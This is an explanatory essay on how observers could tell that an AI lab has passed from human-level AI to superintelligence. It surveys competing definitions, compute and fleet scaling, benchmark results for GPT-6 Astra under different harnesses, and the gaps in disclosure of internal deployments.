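# From artificial general intelligence to superintelligence inside an AI lab: what would mark the shift

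## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system far more capable than humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are building increasingly capable general-purpose models, and leaders in the field have long predicted that AI will surpass human ability altogether. If that happens, it will most likely happen inside one of these labs, on its own computers and with its own staff as the first users. The question is how anyone would know. A marker is an observable sign that somebody puts forward as evidence that a lab has passed from AGI to superintelligence.

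Both definitions are incomplete. The first doesn't specify which human or which tasks, and the second doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical people, the best experts alive or a company with fifty thousand employees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as "a family of related concepts" and warns against treating it as one well-defined threshold. The same caution applies to superintelligence, with the added difficulty that nobody has yet seen one.

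### Meaning, evidence and purpose

Disputes about superintelligence often mix up what the word means, what would show that it applies, and why anybody needs to know.

Writers have to choose what "superintelligence" means, because no experiment can settle whether it has to outperform the best living chemist or the whole chemical industry. That choice can have large consequences. Sarma and colleagues point to a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A reader who took both for forecasts of AGI would see a disagreement of 69 years, much of which comes from the wording of the question.

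Even a clear definition of superintelligence may come without a working test for it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered, among other models, an unreleased one it calls Model 2. Axios noted in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in ability. An exact definition of superintelligence would therefore not help Anthropic measure how far Model 2 falls short of it.

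The choice of marker also depends on how the answer will be used. A safety team deciding when to tighten security wants an early warning and can tolerate some false alarms, since dangerous abilities can matter well before a product is in wide use. A contract that changes the parties' rights when a certain level of AI arrives needs a condition that an arbitrator can apply, and a law needs one that a regulator can check without relying on the company's claims. Forecasters need a question that will have a definite answer. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction platforms therefore have to narrow "AGI" to criteria that somebody can verify, and that because narrower targets are easier to hit, the platforms' dates are probably too early for anyone with a broader idea of AGI. In wargames held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much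 warning they believed they had.

### One model, many copies

A lab trains a large model once. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips working together adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until it performs well. To use the model, the lab loads the resulting file of weights onto chips and gives the model a task. The lab can load the same file onto as many chips as it owns or rents.

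A copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, but each has its own task, harness and record of what it has done. The harness is the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. One copy may be fixing a bug while another reads experiment logs. A lab's fleet is all the copies it runs at one time, together with the software that divides work among them. The same trained model can also have more than one name. For example, Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single new model.

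Copies of an AI differ from employees in ways that matter for the whole question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and revised in November, starts from the fact that an AI's program and memory are both data. A lab can therefore duplicate a copy along with everything it has learned on the job. If one copy has spent hours getting to know a large codebase, the lab can turn it into a hundred copies that know it equally well. The lab can also halt them all tonight and resume them in a month exactly where they stopped.

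The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that sustaining Moore's law, the decades-long exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. The industry took decades to recruit and train those people. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if AI copies could do the research, somebody could start about 20 times as many within hours by reassigning chips from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new ones.

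Speed is also adjustable, within limits. Better hardware can run a copy's steps faster, and extra hardware can let it work on several lines of thought at once. The useful measure for comparison with people is serial speed, which is how many times faster than a human one copy completes a task from start to finish. Adding copies often does little to increase it. A hundred copies can read a hundred papers at once, but only one can work at a time on a calculation in which every step depends on the step before. Running a copy faster also does not speed up the rest of the world. A digital researcher still has to wait for the results of its experiments, and a chip factory takes a long time to build however quickly it is designed.

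### Inference compute and effective compute

Computing power, or "compute", limits the size of a fleet. A lab uses training compute to make a model and inference compute to run it. It has to divide its chips between these uses, and between its customers and its own researchers. It can use inference compute to run more copies, run copies faster, or let each copy reason for longer before it answers. Longer reasoning improves the answers, though in today's models the gains level off fairly soon.

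Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, which a count of chips leaves out. If a lab with 100,000 chips finds a way to run the same model with a third of the computation, it can run three times as many copies, as if it had 300,000 chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly rates. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need only about a third of the computation for the same result. That gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Each factor is uncertain and the product more so, and other published estimates are mostly higher. Ten years of tenfold annual growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

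It would be risky to assume that investment will grow that fast for a decade. Without that growth, the other two factors combine to give 4.5 a year, and Genewein and colleagues use a cautious 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $244,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. The saving would be smaller if useful work moved to larger models that cost more to run. Even if a lab stopped improving its model's abilities and kept its budget flat, it could run roughly four times as many copies each year.

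### Why outsiders may learn of it late

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing AI use inside the companies that develop it, starts from the premise that these companies will be the first to use the most advanced systems. A lab can use a model to work on the lab's own code as soon as the model is trained, while a public release has to wait for further safety tests, enough chips to serve customers, and a commercial decision.

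Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably within the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the time when it measurably changes society. The gaps can be long, as when American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. But deployment can be fast, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

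Something like this gap already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, while only certain customers had access to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, in which case the public might never use the strongest ones.

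Outsiders learn a good deal from a public release, because users share what they find and independent testers publish scores. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals, and contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. Some AI rules do cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how the developer has used a model. Neither specifies what a company should disclose about its internal deployments, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026). That paper proposes disclosing, among other things,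 the share of a lab's internal inference compute that goes to its internally deployed models, which would help outsiders judge what those models can do.

"Internal deployment" also needs a definition. Earlier authors counted only systems available exclusively to the company that made them. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use it too. Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment under the older definition as soon as the first customer got access, but it remained one under the newer definition. The newer definition seems better for following what a lab can do.

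### Threshold or continuum

Even someone with full access to the lab might find no moment at which AGI became superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, meaning that ability rises without a natural break, so any threshold is a line drawn by definition. They rely on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure from 2007 that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, giving simpler tasks more weight. AGI and superintelligence lie far apart on that scale, and the authors see no need to fix the exact score at which either begins. They informally describe superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

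The Legg-Hutter score cannot serve as a marker, because no computer can calculate it. Practical tests cover a finite list of tasks, and the way they are scored can make steady improvement look like a breakthrough. If a model must get all ten steps of a job right, it completes 35 percent of jobs when it is 90 percent reliable on each step, and 90 percent of jobs when it is 99 percent reliable. A test that counts only finished jobs would show a large jump even if reliability on each step rose steadily. Current models are also already superhuman in many respects and weak in others, so there is no single date on which models surpass humans.

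People in the industry sometimes talk as if they will recognise the start of AGI only afterwards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could eventually be seen as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). That is a guess about how others will later label the model, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular test.

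Thresholds can be useful even on a continuum. Driving ability declines gradually with each drink, but the law still sets a blood-alcohol limit because police and courts need one. That limit reflects a decision about acceptable risk, which chemistry alone could not determine. Any line between AGI and superintelligence will be the same kind of decision, so it is worth asking who drew it and for what purpose.

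### One copy, the fleet or the whole lab

A line also needs something to apply to, and speaking about "the AI" makes it unclear what that is. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it judged that in AI research and development the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers".

Taken together, copies of Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The picture is different for the lab as a whole, including its people, copies of Claude and chips. In August the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported.

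These figures come from different months and different versions of Claude, and the amount of code is a crude measure of research, but the figures are compatible. Writing code is only part of the work, so a model can produce most of the code and still be a weaker researcher than the people around it and speed up the organisation by less than a factor of two.

An assessor has to choose whether to compare a single model, a fleet of copies or the whole lab with a human or a human organisation. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. They also find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to the step from AGI to superintelligence. Someone who tested one copy's general ability but ignored its speed would find it about as capable as a person. Mills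 wrote in November 2026 that internal models had yet to surpass human intellect by far in virtually every field, but a claim about fleets would need separate evidence. Judging the whole lab is also difficult because some of whatever ability it shows belongs to its staff.

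## Human-level general intelligence as the starting line

The path to superintelligence starts at AGI, and in 2026 AI developers and researchers disagreed about whether anyone had reached it. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The organisation behind one of Astra's most impressive test results declined to call it AGI. Some researchers thought AGI had arrived years earlier with the first large language models, while others thought no existing system qualified. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions of AGI that compare AI with different humans on different tasks.

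### Which humans and which tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), finds three conditions in this definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and run largely on its own. Because the charter defines AGI by output, a system could qualify without consciousness or emotion. It would not qualify if it needed a person to approve every step, however brilliant it was.

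"Most" work can mean most jobs, most hours or most money. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a proposal by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that measures work by money. An AI agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Once AI can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI. An AI that could replace highly paid lawyers and engineers would score higher on this measure than on a simple count of jobs.

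Fletcher and Khan also quote Google's definition, AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft's, which refers to matching human performance at all tasks. Both require AI only to equal people, whereas OpenAI's requires it to outperform them. None of the three companies specifies whether "humans" means the best person at each task, a random person or some average. If it means the best person at each task, AGI would already be close to what many people would call superintelligence.

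News reports don't always keep the exact wording of OpenAI's charter. In its report on Astra's launch, Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better, which is stricter than the charter about breadth but more lenient about quality. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used a different formula, systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

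*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, tries to settle which humans AI systems should be compared with. It grades a system's performance separately from its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. Autonomy has its own scale. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so a system's written French is compared with that of people who can write French. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

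Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Morris's competent level. The two are not quite the same. The median person cannot read an X-ray or write a computer program, so a system could beat the population median at those tasks and still be far worse than the median radiologist or programmer. Genewein and colleagues want only a rough starting point, so they don't pursue the difference. They add that a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks, but does not exceed them, would fall between their AGI and their superintelligence.

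### Ten domains of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". It uses methods that psychologists have developed over more than a century to identify and test human mental abilities. The paper divides cognition into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human intelligence. Each domain is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

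| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to complex comprehension | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2 | 4 |
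| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total doubled in two years, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tests for that domain include recalling the gist of a story or film after a delay and sticking to a user's corrections over time. GPT-5 already had the maximum of ten in mathematics, so further progress there cannot raise its total. A score of 100 would show that a model had no serious weakness compared with an educated adult, but would not measure how far the model exceeded one.

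Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude economic value from their definition and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. They also exclude motor skills, because they want to measure mental ability rather than the quality of a robot's hands. The charter's definition is more useful than theirs to a company deciding which staff to replace, but less useful to a psychologist comparing AI with people.

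Adding up the domain scores also lets strengths in some domains make up for serious weaknesses in others. A person who could not form new memories would struggle in almost any job, however good their algebra. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore rescored both models using a range of averages, from the ordinary one, which allows this, to stricter ones that depend mostly on the weakest domain. One of the stricter averages, the geometric mean, is zero if any domain scores zero. Averaged over the range, GPT-5 scores about 24 percent instead of 57. The lower figure seems a better guide to whether a model could work unaided, although it depends on which averages are included.

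Scores for later models are hard to find. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Their definition is a list of abilities that someone has to check by hand for each new model.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him on whether OpenAI had reached AGI: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

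Brockman was vaguer about when it had happened. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. He said OpenAI's founders had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it had not turned out that way. Fortune reports him saying that AGI had come in bits and pieces. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler, a technology writer.

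Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was blunter, posting a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that another 400,000 were on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement of the year. He had said much the same on a podcast in March, before Astra existed. In 2024 he had offered a specific criterion, passing nearly every exam designed for humans, and thought AI might meet it within five years.

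Nvidia profits if people believe that more chips produce more intelligence, and OpenAI profits if customers believe its model is historic. These incentives don't make either man wrong. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published a week after the launch, objects first that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so no one could check it.

The AGI Society then compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation, while Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. For some tests, including Turing's, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody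 had evaluated Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

In the same period, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. The Society also points out that a stronger internal model produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The result is therefore good evidence about what OpenAI had internally, but much weaker evidence that Astra is AGI.

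### Why Astra scored both 62.7 and 99.9 percent

The most widely quoted evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it scores players on how few actions they need as well as how many levels they complete. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it.

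To play, a model needs a harness that shows it the screen and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, used for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 percent with the adapter, at about $19,000.

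OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the history passed 175,000 characters, cut off the oldest moves too. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

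Astra's results suggest that memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points above its best score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

ARC Prize now publishes both the standard and adapted scores, and there is a reasonable case for each. ARC Prize told The Decoder in July that standard conditions keep comparisons between companies fair, and that it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains and sells its models with the extra memory, and that human players don't lose their train of thought after every move either. The adapted score seems more useful for judging what a lab has, because the lab will run its model in whatever harness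 works best. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent, a very large improvement for one generation. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent, which isn't a fair comparison because the 99.9 percent came from a different harness.

The comparison also depends on which humans are used. ARC Prize states that humans can solve every game, and Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than ARC Prize's human baseline on 96 percent of levels. But that baseline leaves out people who gave up. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48 percent. If that is about right, Astra probably beat the average tester even in the standard harness, though the comparison is rough because the two scores may come from different sets of games.

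ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks.

People also disagree about what kind of memory AGI needs. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that true AGI might need a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman thought it was a minor detail whether memories are stored in a model's weights or in a file of notes, as long as the system can learn from its user and adapt. If he is right, a better harness could fill much of the gap in long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues found. The ARC-AGI-3 scores only partly support this, because remembering the last hundred moves of a game is much easier than learning a job over a year.

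### Jaggedness

AI researchers call a model's abilities "jagged" when they are very uneven by human standards. OpenAI's Astra is an example. *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports that the model scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped improve a bound on how close together prime numbers can occur. It also reports scores of 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which is closer to everyday office processes.

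Wu attributes the difference to the kind of task. Astra does very well when the rules are clear and someone can verify the answer, but it still fails often when the work is long and the goal is vague. A mathematics problem states exactly what counts as a solution, while a request to "sort out the supplier accounts" may involve missing invoices, two colleagues who disagree, and an exception that nobody wrote down. Fletcher and Khan worry that most benchmarks therefore make AI systems look more capable than they are, because a benchmark has to specify its tasks and much of human competence is the ability to handle tasks that nobody has specified.

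There is better evidence for Astra's strengths than for its weaknesses. OpenAI's tables give no human scores for AutomationBench or Agents' Last Exam, so a score of 41.4 percent doesn't by itself prove that Astra is worse than an ordinary office worker, who might also fail many of the tasks. Weak areas can also improve quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 18.1 percent on AutomationBench.

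A single overall score hides most of this. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI reports 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who judged by the index alone would see almost no progress from Sol to Astra, and would have more reason to say that Anthropic had reached AGI than that OpenAI had.

People who use the model disagree about it as well. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived when models mastered language, because from then on people could ask them to do almost anything. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, looks instead at how efficiently models learn. He thinks today's systems are not yet general, because a truly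 intelligent machine would learn far more from far less reading.

### Why the first AGI will already be superhuman in places

Genewein and colleagues conclude from this unevenness that the first system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman on many of them.

For example, a hypothetical jagged model is tested on 100 equally important tasks. It ranks at the 99th percentile of humans on its best task, the 98th on its next best, and so on down to the bottom. It reaches the human median on 50 tasks, so someone who sets the bar at half of all tasks would call it AGI. On its ten best tasks, it is already at the 90th percentile or higher.

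A more cautious assessor might require the model to reach the human median on 90 tasks. If every skill improves by 40 percentile points, the model meets that standard too, but it also reaches or passes the top of the human range on 40 tasks. Real abilities don't all improve at the same rate, and a lab could reduce that number by working mainly on the model's weaknesses, but it would have little reason to make the model worse at what it already does well, such as mathematics.

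An AGI would not yet be a superintelligence, but some of the consequences people expect from superintelligence can arrive before everyone agrees that AGI has. Axios reported that Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, which means it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. The same model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

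## How superintelligence has been defined and how high each definition sets the bar

An AI that matches the median person on most tasks will be far better than people at some of them, but few would call it a superintelligence for that alone. Definitions of superintelligence differ in which humans the AI has to beat, on how many tasks and by how much, and most don't specify all three. The oldest definitions compare the AI with a single very clever person, while one of the newest, from Google DeepMind, compares it with an organisation the size of a large company.

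### Better than any individual

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought nobody would need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

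Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but a machine that was brilliant only at designing AI could start the same explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reserve "superintelligence" for systems that are broadly superior to humans, and call a system that does AI research without human researchers "Recursive AI". Recursive AI could lead to superintelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did the most to popularise the word "superintelligence", defined it in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". These fields include scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. "Practically every" is slightly easier to satisfy than Good's "all", since a machine could fall short in a few fields and still qualify. The definition leaves open whether the intellect runs on one computer, a network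 of them or lab-grown brain tissue, and whether it is conscious.

He also explained why existing organisations don't qualify. A company or the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but it isn't an intellect, and it is much worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains two other definitions. In one, which Hendrycks and colleagues adopt, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The other, quoted by Wilks (2019), requires outperforming "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The first could be read as a comparison with typical humans, while the second specifies the best humans but requires only "many" domains. Wilks explains that the definition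 has to mention several domains because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess.

AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, describes the first of these wordings as by far the highest bar in its list of common terms, which includes AGI and human-level AI. But none of the definitions puts a number on "greatly", Good's "far" or Bostrom's earlier "much", so it is unclear whether a system 20 percent better than the best person at everything would qualify.

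In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He equated superintelligence with "AI++", a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

AI++ could be an extremely high bar, perhaps higher than any of the later definitions set. No number of mice could design a bridge, however well organised, and if an AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, no company could compete with it. The definition is also very hard to apply, because it requires placing a mouse, a genius and a machine on a single scale. Chalmers knew this and assumed such a scale for the sake of argument. He also assumed that speeding up a system does not by itself make it more intelligent.

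### Twice the gap between the best and the median

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to base the margin on something easier to estimate, how much people differ from each other. Its *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as that professional exceeds the median one.

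Kokotajlo and Lifland mean a gap twice as large "in log space", which amounts to counting doublings. If the best programmer is eight times as good as the median programmer, the gap between them is three doublings. A superintelligence would be six doublings above the best programmer, or 64 times as good as the best and 512 times as good as the median.

The same sentence of the forecast also describes the AI as "2 doublings more" above the best than the best is above the median, which is a different rule. If the best programmer is three doublings above the median, this rule puts the AI five doublings above the best, or only 32 times as good. (The sentence is about AI researchers, but the definition of superintelligence uses the same "2x" without explaining it.) Someone who had not read the explanation might also measure the gap in ordinary units. If the median programmer scores 1 and the best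 scores 8, the gap is 7, and twice that gap above the best puts the AI at 22, or 2.75 times the best.

| How to read "twice the gap" | AI compared with the best, if the best is 2 times the median | If the best is 4 times the median | If the best is 8 times the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many doublings | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| Two more doublings | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
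| Twice the gap in ordinary units | 2 times | 2.5 times | 2.75 times |

The first two readings agree only when the best professional is exactly four times as good as the median. The log-space reading seems to be the intended one, because it is the only explanation of the two in which anything is "2x".

Under that reading, the bar depends on how much people vary. If the best person in a job is 10 percent better than the median, a superintelligence has to be 21 percent better than the best. Many tasks also have no natural unit, so it isn't clear what comforting a grieving friend 64 times as well as the best counsellor would mean. Other tasks have a maximum score. If the best person scores 98 percent on a test, no system could score 64 times as much.

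The group changed its measure in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) expresses the gap in standard deviations, which describe how far a member of a population is from the middle. The method is to imagine an endless supply of professionals drawn from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. A bell curve then converts the AI's percentile in that imaginary population into standard deviations. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence has to be six above the best human, or nine above the median, a level that only about one person in nine billion billion would reach.

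This solves the problem of units, since a ranking is enough to place someone on a bell curve. But no sample of real people could show what performance at nine standard deviations looks like, so the exact figure is more a way to explain the idea than something a lab could measure.

The revision also changes who counts as the median professional. In a profession as selective as concert piano, the median performer is already superb, so an AI could double the gap between the median and the best by being only slightly better than the best. The AI Futures Project instead imagines that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the task, and uses the median performer in that group. The revision also replaces "virtually all cognitive tasks" with 95 percent of the remote jobs in the United States. The AI must be able to automate those jobs, at the required quality,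 after three months of preparation with the resources of a large technology company.

### Better than large organisations

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than the Google DeepMind levels of AGI, whose top level requires an AI to outperform every individual. They compare a superintelligence with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The AI has to beat the group reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group of 30,000 would put in 300,000 years of expert work, and the AI would have about one year to do better.

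Genewein and colleagues also let the size of the human group vary by task. They count the best result that people could achieve, whether it comes from an ideally sized team or from one person working alone. This addresses Bostrom's observation that organisations are bad at many things. A superintelligence would have to outperform, for example, both 30,000 engineers at designing an airliner and one good talker at holding a conversation.

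No one can test an AI against 30,000 experts working for a decade with computers from 2010, but past research allows a rough comparison. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of AI systems, including OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof and faster methods for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing. Researchers had worked on both problems for well over ten years without getting these results. The comparison favors the AI, because neither problem ever had tens of thousands of people working on it. It also covers only mathematics. The definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the office tasks in AutomationBench.

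AAI-5, the top level in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), also requires an AI to beat groups of experts, but measures the margin differently. For each family of tasks, an assessor divides the AI's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, a measure of how much of the lead could be due to chance. The result must be at least 2 in every family.

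A lead can be statistically significant and still be tiny. Suppose a family has 100 tasks and the AI's lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error is then 5 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.5, so an average lead of one point is statistically significant. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of a tenth of a point would be significant too, but few people would say that an AI with that lead "greatly exceeds" those it was compared with.

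The scale makes up for this by requiring the AI's self-improvement to keep accelerating. The AI also has to score close to the maximum for coordination and for embodiment, its ability to act in the physical world. A system that outperformed every organisation but had stopped improving would not qualify. That seems wrong for a definition of superintelligence, because how capable a system is doesn't depend on how fast it is still improving.

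### Human ability as a moving target

Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 as the cutoff for the experts' technology because human ability changes. People with better schools, textbooks and software can do more, which keeps raising the level an AI has to exceed. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Experts limited to ten years and the technology of 2010 could not do this.

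A fixed date has its own drawback. Suppose a system built in 2035 easily outperforms the experts of 2010, but ordinary companies in 2035 have good AI tools and do almost as well as the system. It would meet DeepMind's definition without giving its owner much of an advantage over anyone. With a moving baseline, a system that would have amazed everyone in 2026 might never count as superintelligent, because each year's companies would be using the previous year's AI.

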